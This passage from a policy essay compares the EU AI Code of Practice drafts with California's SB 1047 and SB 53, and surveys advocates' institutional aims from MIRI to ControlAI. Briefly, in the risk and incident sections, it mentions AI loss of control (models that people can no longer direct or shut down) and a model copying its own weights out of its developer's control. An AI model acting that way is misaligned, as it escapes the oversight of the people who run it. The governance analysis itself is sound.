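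The final text also says evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The British and American institutes had only "a limited period" to test o1. Measure 3.5 requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. Companies can't punish these evaluators for publishing what they find, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

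Supporters of outside testing therefore got more in the final text than in the second draft, despite the companies' objections. But the final text asks for less external auditing. The second draft encouraged companies to let outsiders review their whole safety framework, and one of its indicators was a positive report from an external auditor on whether the company followed the framework. In the final text, the company assesses its own framework at least once a year, with external assurance only "as appropriate".

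The code requires outside evaluations but not outside audits. The AI Office can do part of an auditor's job, because it receives the unredacted framework and the report on each model. California had no comparable office after SB 1047 lost its proposed regulator, so the bill's sponsors had more reason to fight for audits.

### Which risks count

The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft moved automated research into "loss of human oversight", which left five. Signatories would have had to treat all of them as systemic. The chairs' example of large-scale discrimination was automated decision systems that illegally discriminate against many people.

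The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list. Under Measure II.3.1, companies had to consider other risks only if they could reasonably foresee them and the risks were specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission in March 2025. They argued that the draft made assessing many risks to fundamental rights voluntary, which was not what legislators had agreed.

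The main answer to this complaint is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The chairs called this the core of the definition in their closing statement of July 2025, in a passage about how many companies the rules should cover. Simple software can reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, so such discrimination isn't specific to frontier AI. Other parts of the Act deal with AI in hiring and similar uses.

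This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it doesn't fully explain what happened. The definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and in December 2024 the same chairs applied it and kept discrimination on the list. They evidently changed their minds about how to apply it, or others persuaded them to.

The final text has four compulsory risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
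- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also work through five categories, including fundamental rights, to list other possible risks. The examples include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company can drop a risk from this list if it finds the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, would have no significant impact on the European market, or couldn't spread widely. For the risks that remain, the company may use looser criteria than for the four compulsory risks, which need measurable thresholds.

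The critics are right that the code's protection of rights weakened between December and July, although "voluntary" is too strong a word for the final version. Protection did improve in the rules on reporting incidents. Under the second draft, companies were to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and the examples left out violations of fundamental rights. Under the final text, companies have 15 days to report such violations when their model is involved.

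Three of the four risks that the code requires companies to assess are the ones safety advocates talk about most. This supports the complaint that the code covers too few harms, which is separate from the charge of solutionism.

### Whistleblowers and safety culture

European law already protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Many respondents to the first draft still wanted the code to repeat the law's most important duties, and the chairs agreed. Commitment 18 of the second draft required companies with more than 50 employees to have confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. It encouraged smaller companies to adopt similar protections. In response to other suggestions, the chairs added voluntary measures to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can question decisions about risk.

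The third draft was shorter, and Commitment II.13 made it more useful in one respect. Companies would promise not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks, whether or not anyone had broken the law. They would also tell workers once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

The final text no longer includes the separate commitment. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists seven possible signs of one, including not retaliating against whistleblowers and telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year. But the signs are only examples, so a company could argue on other grounds that its culture is healthy. The final text has no notes on changes, and it is unclear who wanted the separate commitment removed.

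In a joint statement published with the code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups cited "the limitations of current legal protections" and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and set response times. The statement is better evidence of what they wanted than Measure 8.3, because they no longer needed wording that companies would accept. The channel would help officials learn what companies had left out of their reports but would not change any model, which fits the broader-means reading.

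### Incident reports

Incident reporting seems to have caused little dispute. Respondents to the first draft liked the idea but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how companies should find and report one. The first draft was inconsistent about near misses, in which a serious incident almost happens. The second draft encouraged companies to report near misses but did not require it. It set no fixed deadlines and instead used the Act's phrase "without undue delay".

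The final text has deadlines, which run from the day a company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

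A company has longer to report a death than a stolen model, possibly because a thief can copy or use the weights straight away, so officials need to act quickly, whereas it may take time to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. The company must also report suspicions that are reasonably likely to be true. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

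The code treats stolen weights much more strictly than California's SB 53, which counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The code also covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company's control. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but when they report an incident, they must include any relevant data on near misses.

### How the final chapter works

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, listed in the order a company would manage a risk. The first six deal with the decision to build or release a model.

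A company first writes a safety framework (Commitment 1), which sets out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. The company then identifies the risks its model could pose and describes how each might lead to harm (Commitment 2). To analyse these risks (Commitment 3), it collects background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

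Under Commitment 4, the company then compares the estimated risk with its own criteria and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and assess it again.

Commitment 5 covers safeguards such as filtering a model's training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests or giving access only to vetted users. Commitment 6 covers security against theft. Companies choose which attackers to defend against, but these must at least include a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The third draft had instead used level 3 of RAND's security scale as the benchmark. Companies don't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download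 a more capable one.

Under the remaining commitments, the company sends the AI Office a report on each model (Commitment 7), assigns responsibility for risk at every level from the board down (Commitment 8), reports serious incidents (Commitment 9), and keeps records for the AI Office (Commitment 10). Commitment 8 describes an arrangement that counts as compliance, in which the executive who monitors risk can't also be in charge of research or products. This separation means that nobody has to check a launch that may affect their own bonus.

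### A model near a threshold

The code lets each company choose its own threshold. For example, a company that is training a model and is worried about biological weapons might define a dangerous tier in its framework as the point at which untrained people can complete 50 percent (an invented figure) of the steps in a simulated laboratory task with the model's help.

During training the company runs quick automated tests at set points, such as each time it has doubled the computing power used. One of these tests suggests that the model is approaching the dangerous tier, so the company begins a full assessment. Its own staff and outside evaluators test a version with few safeguards. They must try as hard to bring out its abilities as a real attacker would. With its help, untrained people complete 42 percent of the steps. The company estimates that its tests could be too low by 10 percentage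 points, so it adds a margin:

42 + 10 = 52 percent

This is above the threshold of 50, so the company has to treat the tier as reached and can't release the model in this form. It trains the model to refuse the relevant requests, adds filters, and plans to begin with vetted users. Testers then try to get around these protections. If people using the protected version never exceed 15 percent, the company could reasonably accept the risk, since adding the same margin brings the figure to only 25. If the testers keep getting around the protections, the company can't release the model, whatever it has spent on training.

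The AI Office receives the framework within five business days of the company approving it, so it knows about the 50 percent threshold before the release. By the day of the release it should also have the Model Report, which contains the test results, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, what would change that judgment, and how it decided. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the company submits its main reasons on time.

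By then Europeans may already be using the model. The chairs accepted this timing after companies objected to anything resembling advance approval. If the AI Office thinks the company made the wrong decision, it has to rely on its powers under the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

The code also has a gap in how it covers internal use. A company must submit a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. If it cancels the release but lets its own researchers use the model, the AI Office might never receive a report. SB 53 handles this better because it requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

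Like SB 1047, the code allows for the possibility that no safeguard is good enough. This counts against the narrower charge of solutionism. However, the code leaves each company to judge its own model.

### Sorting the ten commitments

| Commitment | Class | Also arguable as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and security framework | Organisational | Technical |
| 2. Risk identification | Organisational | |
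| 3. Risk analysis, including evaluations | Technical | |
| 4. Acceptance decision | Organisational | Public power |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Technical | |
| 6. Security mitigations | Technical | |
| 7. Model Reports | Organisational | Public power |
| 8. Responsibility for risk | Organisational | |
| 9. Incident reports | Organisational | Public power |
| 10. Records and publication | Organisational | Public power |

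This gives three technical requirements, seven organisational duties and no public powers. If every commitment that gives officials information or something to enforce counts as a public power, there are three technical requirements, three organisational duties and four public powers. The chapter's glossary divides the commitments in nearly the same way, with 5 and 6 as safety and security measures and 1 and 7 to 10 as governance.

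The code contains few public powers because a voluntary code can't give the AI Office new authority, and the Act had already given it some. The closing statement by the chairs of the safety groups is a better guide to what they thought the public side lacked. Besides the whistleblower channel, they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to grow to 200. They also asked for a unit to track frontier AI developments, regular updates to the code, and more cooperation with other governments.

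Most of the staffing passage in the chairs' statement is about hiring "world-leading technical talent", and it cites the British institute's recruitment from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as an example. The chairs said nothing about hiring lawyers or social scientists. This emphasis fits the vehicle reading, since people who think of regulation as a way to check tests would want technical staff. It also fits people who mainly wanted officials to be able to stand up to companies, because a regulator that can't understand a Model Report can't challenge it.

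### Did companies have privileged access?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of giving AI companies privileged access to the drafting. Their main evidence was that the chairs held separate workshops for model providers, while most other participants had only large online meetings and written comments.

The second and third drafts disclose the workshops, listing them alongside the surveys, the working groups, and meetings with member states and the European Parliament. The chairs wrote that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible, and invited written feedback from all participants. Treating companies differently also had a legal basis, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics may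 "support the process". Because companies are free to reject the code, the chairs also had an obvious reason to find out what companies would accept.

None of this refutes the complaint, which was about unequal access. Whether the access changed the code is harder to say, because companies could also make their case in the surveys. The chairs' notes in the European Commission's second draft record several changes that followed objections from providers or from unnamed respondents:

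- Model Reports became due at release and not before.
- Companies could remove more commercial information from the versions they published.
- A company's report no longer had to match the documents it had used internally to make its decision.
- Outside assessment before release became compulsory only in certain cases.

The last concession had been largely reversed by July, but the one on publication had grown. The second draft still required companies to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents. Measure 10.2 of the final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies had complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The AI Office still receives the full versions, so the change mainly reduces what the public can see. In California, by contrast, negotiations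 had expanded public disclosure while removing the proposed regulator.

The publication rule is also the clearest evidence in the code that the drafters did not value public oversight for its own sake. If they had, they would have had good reason to defend publication even where it did not reduce risk. But they may have tried and failed, or concluded that the Act gave them no basis for it.

### Were the technical and the social kept apart?

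The drafting did begin with the split that Dobbe criticised, with one group working on technical mitigation and another on governance. The final text puts their work in a single chapter, and its central decision, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, depends on both. A company can't satisfy Commitment 4 with tests alone, because someone has to make that judgement, and Commitment 8 requires the company to decide who. The code also lists the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the surrounding society among the things that can make a model dangerous.

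The complaint is stronger if it is about how demanding the rules are. Companies must meet "at least" the state of the art when they evaluate a model, and the code gives detailed criteria for accurate and reproducible tests. Its rules on whom companies consult and who evaluates their models are much looser. Measure 3.1 lists eight ways to collect background information about a risk. One is to consult communities and vulnerable groups, but a company can choose web searches and literature reviews instead. Evaluators can qualify with a doctorate, a published testing method or three years of relevant work, and the code doesn't require anyone to speak for the people the model might harm.

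Part of the difference comes from the Act, because Article 55 requires evaluations and does not mention consultation. Precise rules may also be easier to write for tests than for a company's culture. If a rule told companies exactly how to encourage dissent, they might produce training materials and change little else. Still, the drafters could have made consultation compulsory for at least some risks, such as manipulation, where ordinary users know things that engineers don't.

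### Who signed

The European Commission's list of 21 companies includes OpenAI and other American developers, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. The rest are mostly smaller firms, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. The list has no Chinese developers.

Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025 and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so at least one frontier developer found promises about catastrophic risk easier to accept than rules about training data.

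The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety rules. The chairs drafted these rules assuming they would apply to 5 to 15 companies, so many of the 21 signatories have probably accepted duties they don't expect to have. The signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. There they can regularly discuss with the regulator what vague terms such as "appropriate" mean.

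## What participants say institutions are for

It is hard to tell from laws, staff lists and drafts what the people behind them wanted, but some of them have explained their aims in blog posts, press releases and policy papers. They were nearly always trying to persuade someone, such as a governor, a voter or a potential recruit, and chose their reasons to suit that audience.

### From AI companies to the civil service

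Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes his job there as "technical work motivated by policy". He wants to inform governments about AI risks and to improve "our societal ability to coordinate on decisions to reduce risk".

He argues that safety research is moving too slowly. Every existing technical approach still has to reach important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone can rely on it, and researchers have known about many of the remaining problems for years. He thinks most people at AI companies mean well, but the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution. Governments can help companies coordinate on safer choices, and can make better decisions themselves if the risks are public.

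Irving also thought coordination was under-resourced. All safety work was short of people, but senior researchers who worked close to policy were especially rare, so he expected to achieve more at the institute than in a company's safety team. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. He also preferred the institute because he was uneasy that safety research inside a company can speed up AI, though he thought the benefits were often worth it.

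His account fits the broader-means reading best, because he wants the institute to produce coordination and informed decisions. It also partly fits the vehicle reading. He expects good technical solutions "given sufficient time", so coordination is valuable partly because it gives researchers that time. He doesn't say whether the public has a right to decide, but his post ends by inviting research scientists and engineers to apply for jobs, so he would naturally choose reasons that appeal to them.

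### Advocates in California

Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in August 2024 that with SB 1047 he was "simply requiring these labs to perform the safety testing" they had already promised. He was answering critics who called the bill extreme, and the mildest way to describe it was as a law that made companies keep their word, so the quote is weaker evidence for the vehicle reading than it appears out of context. Other supporters talked more about the companies' conduct, arguing that Silicon Valley had failed to regulate itself on data privacy and hate speech and did not deserve to be trusted again.

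Wiener told KQED that he had removed the Frontier Model Division and limited the state's power to sue largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while California faced a huge budget deficit. Calvin had blamed worries about institutional overhead. The two explanations are compatible, and neither suggests that the sponsors had stopped wanting a regulator, though a politician who had never cared much about the regulator could have given the same reasons.

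A year later, supporters of SB 53 justified it differently. Senator Scott Wiener's office collected statements from eight of them while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Five praised information, evidence or transparency, and none praised testing requirements. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, welcomed "the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI". Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher, expected the bill to produce public information that would reveal threats in time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also backed SB 1047, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

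These statements fit the broader-means reading, but they don't show that advocates had changed their minds about tests. Calvin had praised SB 1047's testing requirements while the bill still had them. SB 53 no longer required any particular test, so advocates had no such requirement to praise. Press statements tend to follow the text of the bill, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would have asked for if they had written the bill themselves.

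### The chairs of the EU code

After they finished bargaining with companies, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the code's safety chapter published a closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. In it, they asked the European Commission to fill gaps in the law "to ensure effective oversight for addressing systemic risk from frontier AI".

This is the broader-means reading again, because effective oversight need not be a technical result, and the details support it. The chairs asked for a foresight unit because they had noticed that AI Office staff were always working to urgent deadlines and that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier and think about what it meant for the office. They suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. They also thought the AI Office should use what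 it learns from companies' reports when it works with other governments.

Some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models, which would have reduced the number of companies under public control. People who want officials to concentrate on the largest dangers would have more reason to ask for this than people who value public control of AI companies for its own sake.

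### Two early blueprints

Two papers from 2023 set out what safety advocates and their allies hoped governments would build. The first, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), appeared in July, before the Bletchley summit and the introduction of SB 1047. It proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and "mechanisms to ensure compliance with safety standards".

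The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. Two of them later took roles in the institutions that followed, Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair of the EU code and Jade Leung as the British institute's chief technology officer. Being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim in the paper.

The sentence about compliance fits the vehicle reading almost perfectly, since experts work out what a safe developer does and the state makes sure every developer does it. But the standards covered more than engineering. They included outside scrutiny, and a risk assessment could lead to a decision not to deploy the model.

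Anderljung and colleagues also discussed licences. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, where a company can't sell a new drug until it has passed the proper tests. They argued that this might not be enough for AI, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers often use models internally first. The state might therefore license development too, much as the US requires a special certificate before test flights of experimental aircraft. They wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation seemed inadequate, and warned that premature rules could become rigid while people were still learning what the technology could do.

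Their second building block is closer to the broader-means reading. They called information the "lifeblood" of governance and suggested officials could get it through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblowers. They also wanted consumer representatives and AI ethics experts to help set the standards. This would give people outside the industry a part in the process, but the paper mainly treats their input as a way to produce good standards.

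The second paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), came out that October, and *Science* published it the following May. It called for national institutions and international governance "to enforce standards preventing recklessness and misuse". Recklessness is something companies do, so this sentence fits the broader-means reading better than the one about compliance.

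The 25 authors also wrote that they did not know whether technical work could "fundamentally solve these challenges in time", which directly answers the narrower charge of solutionism. If safety remained too difficult, they wrote, extreme governance measures would be necessary. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt them in response to worrying capabilities "until adequate protections are ready".

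Bengio and colleagues wanted some of these rules to take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and to relax if progress slowed, so that people who disagreed about the speed of progress could still agree on a policy. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer would have to submit a safety case. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and outside auditors to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. California and the EU both left the initial judgement about acceptable risk to the company.

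Critics could find support in the same paper. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. More awkwardly, their research challenges include finding "methods" to integrate the values of the many populations that AI will affect, a task other people would give to legislatures or citizens' assemblies. Bengio and colleagues may have meant only that engineers need better ways to act on what the public decides, but they proposed no body through which the public would decide it.

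### Institutions that could stop development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest example of an organisation that turned to law because it had lost faith in a technical solution. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that a programme of alignment research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and that by 2023 the organisation thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the problem in time. MIRI also thought that politicians and the public had reacted to the danger more sensibly than it had expected. It now put more hope in an international agreement than in a technical solution, the reverse of its view until recently.

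MIRI's new policy goal was an "international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI". If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. Bourgon thought such efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed worse. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

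The vehicle reading does not fit this well, because MIRI had no technical measure that it wanted governments to spread. It wanted governments to have the power to stop AI development, which is a clear case of the broader-means reading. One staff member disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's main strength, that it should develop technical work to support safety standards, and that persuading company leaders would achieve more over the next one to three years than regulation would. That position is much closer to the vehicle reading, even though MIRI as a whole had moved further from that reading than any other organisation.

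*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a research agenda of about 400 questions on the off switch. It compares four possible futures: a coordinated halt, an American national project to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It rates the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but as medium-risk for harmful "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, which is the same rating it gives light regulation. The medium rating points to an important drawback of the plan, since a body able to stop AI development everywhere would have to monitor computer chips on a vast scale, and a government could abuse that power.

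ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a similar sequence in *A Narrow Path*. Countries would first create laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. International bodies would then keep rivalry between states from undoing the ban. After that, researchers could work on the science needed to build powerful AI under human control. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, also wants governments to agree on a pause.

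ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls on supporters to design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a stance. ControlAI praises this as working through "the very institutions that power our societies". That language suggests it values the institutions as ends in themselves, but the plan has supporters design the policies before they talk to the public. ControlAI values democratic institutions here mainly as the proper and most direct route to a ban it already favours.

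### Buying time for research

Other advocates, including Irving, want governments to slow AI down because they think research could succeed with more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

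The two groups want similar bodies for reasons that seem opposite. One expects technical research to fail in the time available and wants a government that can block advanced AI, while the other expects the research to succeed and wants a government that can delay advanced AI until it does. In practice the reasons overlap, because hardly anyone in the first group wants to block it forever. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that a long moratorium would give people time to understand AI well enough to solve the safety problems and to adapt to a world with advanced AI. Some of MIRI's leaders would instead use the time to make humans more intelligent first, then leave alignment to them.

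An older proposal combined the two aims in one institution. *Taking control* (2023) suggested that private companies should stop advancing frontier AI and that only a secure international facility should continue the research, while keeping the risk of extinction "below an acceptable level".

The important difference between these plans is what would bring a halt to an end.

| Source | When development could resume |
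|---|---|
| *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* | When human understanding has changed drastically and the systems are safe from malicious or careless people |
| Barnett and Scher | When the field has justified confidence that progress would not risk catastrophe |
| *A Narrow Path* | When a stable international system exists and researchers can build AI under human control |
| Public statement on superintelligence, late 2025 | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" |

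MIRI and ControlAI make the end of the halt depend mainly on knowledge, security and stable institutions. These conditions would not give the public a way to refuse superintelligence if scientists became confident it was safe. The statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, adds public support as a separate condition. Under that condition, the ban would stay in place without public support even if researchers had solved the technical problem. This fits the ends reading, which is rare among these proposals. But the statement is weak evidence that safety advocates hold that view, because signing it required nothing further of the signatories and many of them had no connection to the safety community.

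The idea has supporters on the community's own forums. One commenter on Bourgon's post wanted the pause to last until there was a global consensus to proceed, with "democratic acceptance of whatever risk remains".

### What surveys asked

People who write manifestos may not be typical. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts in the spring of 2023 to find out which practices had wide support. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, non-profits and other organisations, and 51 replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

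On average, 85.2 percent of respondents supported each practice, and 98 percent, or about 50 of the 51 people, supported the most popular ones.

| Highest average agreement | Score | Lowest average agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 | Notifying other companies | 0.4 |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoiding sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
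| Third-party audits of models | 1.8 | Scrutiny by other companies | 0.7 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.8 | Notifying affected parties | 0.9 |
| Red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 1.8 | Notifying the state before deployment | 0.9 |

The five most popular practices all concern finding or limiting a model's dangers. The "audits of models" are closer to outside evaluations than to checks on a company's conduct. Four of the five least popular practices would have companies inform outsiders or let competitors examine their work. This mildly supports the vehicle reading, but even the least popular practices had more supporters than opponents, and many respondents had no clear view of some of them. Asked about notifying affected parties, 22 percent answered "I don't know". A respondent may have thought those parties deserved to know but doubted that a company could identify them.

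A bigger limitation is that Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents why they supported each measure, and people can want the same evaluation for different reasons. The team, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also deliberately selected respondents for their expertise and willingness to take part. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more on average than academics did (1.54 compared with 1.16), possibly because some of the statements described what the companies were already doing.

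The simple model of lawmaking in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* may be more revealing than the answers. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, those practices inform standards, and governments turn the standards into law, though the team added that these steps often happen in parallel. Law comes last and spreads what companies have already worked out, which is close to the vehicle reading. The model also describes SB 53 fairly well.

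A later survey on a different subject, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts how well they knew safety research, what they believed about the risks, and which arguments changed their minds. The answers could help explain why some people fear AI more than others, but people who fear it equally may still want very different institutions.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what the community should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, but they cast doubt on claims about what the safety community as a whole believes.

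### Counting people and money

If most of the community's people and money went to technical research, that would be some evidence of its priorities. The usual estimate for 2025 is about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers (489 before rounding). But 115 of the non-technical posts are at government bodies or at institutes that mainly study AI's present effects on society. Without them, 374 non-technical posts remain, and their share of the total falls from about 45 percent to

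374 ÷ (374 + 600) ≈ 38 percent.

The rate of growth is also uncertain. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* gives annual growth since 2020 of 21 percent for technical work and 30 percent for non-technical work. If the non-technical side had about 100 people in 2022, three years at that rate would produce

100 × 1.3³ ≈ 220 people,

less than half of the 500 in the 2025 count. Either the earlier count missed many people, the later one casts a wider net, or the growth rate is too low. All the figures at least agree that non-technical work grew faster.

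Funding might be a better measure, because donors have to choose between technical and governance work. EA Crux Project puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, but that total combines the two, so it can't show which one donors preferred. It also leaves out public money, such as the British institute's budget. Even a precise breakdown might not reflect donors' priorities, because computing power and machine learning researchers are expensive. A funder could think governance more important and still spend less on it.

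### The community's culture

Studies of the community's culture may reveal assumptions that its members would never think to mention in a survey. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the community turned its shared moral beliefs into "technical solutions and recommendations for AI policy". It describes a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the community's forums, takes a job building language models, and later realises that the same community is shaping how policymakers think. It also attributes part of the growth in 2022 to money from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which soon went bankrupt.

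They were interested in both technical solutions and policy, which is useful for correcting the expectation that the community produces only technical solutions. But they looked mainly at places such as forums and prize competitions, where people who like technical questions are probably easier to find than people who negotiate with legislators. They did not study how particular laws were drafted.

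Another paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), draws more critical lessons from their work. It highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation, the large influence of a small group on policy, and the risk of a "monoculture" in which everyone reasons alike. The paper proposes a code of conduct to correct these faults, which is a reason to emphasise them. The warning about a monoculture also seems to conflict with the divisions in the 17 interviews, though people can share friends, jargon and habits of argument and still disagree about strategy.

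*AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint from inside the community, which it says admires "lone genius" technical contributions more than building organisations and coordinating people. It contrasts "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, with "king power", such as gathering an army of researchers. If that is right, the community's culture hinders its institutional work, and people who leave research to draft a bill or run a public agency give up some status. The army is meant to solve alignment, however, so even this argument values organisers for the technical work they make possible.

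## How the laws and the code have worked in use

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. Their first months offer some evidence of whether public bodies can now see what AI companies are doing and act on it, or merely receive technical paperwork. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Senator Scott Wiener thought in February that it was too soon to judge his law, SB 53. The evidence still supports only weak conclusions because the rules have been in use for less than a year, companies send many of their reports in confidence, and one incident dominates the public record.

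### What California receives

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through an online portal. Developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use it to send their regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

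In California, an incident report can be very short. The California Legislature required the form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Companies that signed the EU code promise to report much more. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. A European official could use such a report to work out why a safeguard failed, while a Californian official might have to find that out some other way.

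The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a public-records request, CalMatters (2025) explained shortly before the law took effect. The governor and legislators can see them, but possibly with redactions for what companies call trade secrets. The state may also share reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The office will publish its first annual summary in 2027.

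Cal OES doesn't say in its description of the portal who reads the reports or what they know about AI. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, has since joined Cal OES. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office can seek fines under the law, planned in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Neither fact is much evidence of how many reports the state could investigate at once.

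The major developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, but Cal OES says that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. More than ten months after the law took effect, the Carnegie Endowment still listed how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California faced. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, which oversees the law, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She wasn't accusing a particular company, but if she couldn't tell whether companies were complying, the public probably couldn't either.

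### The break-in at Hugging Face

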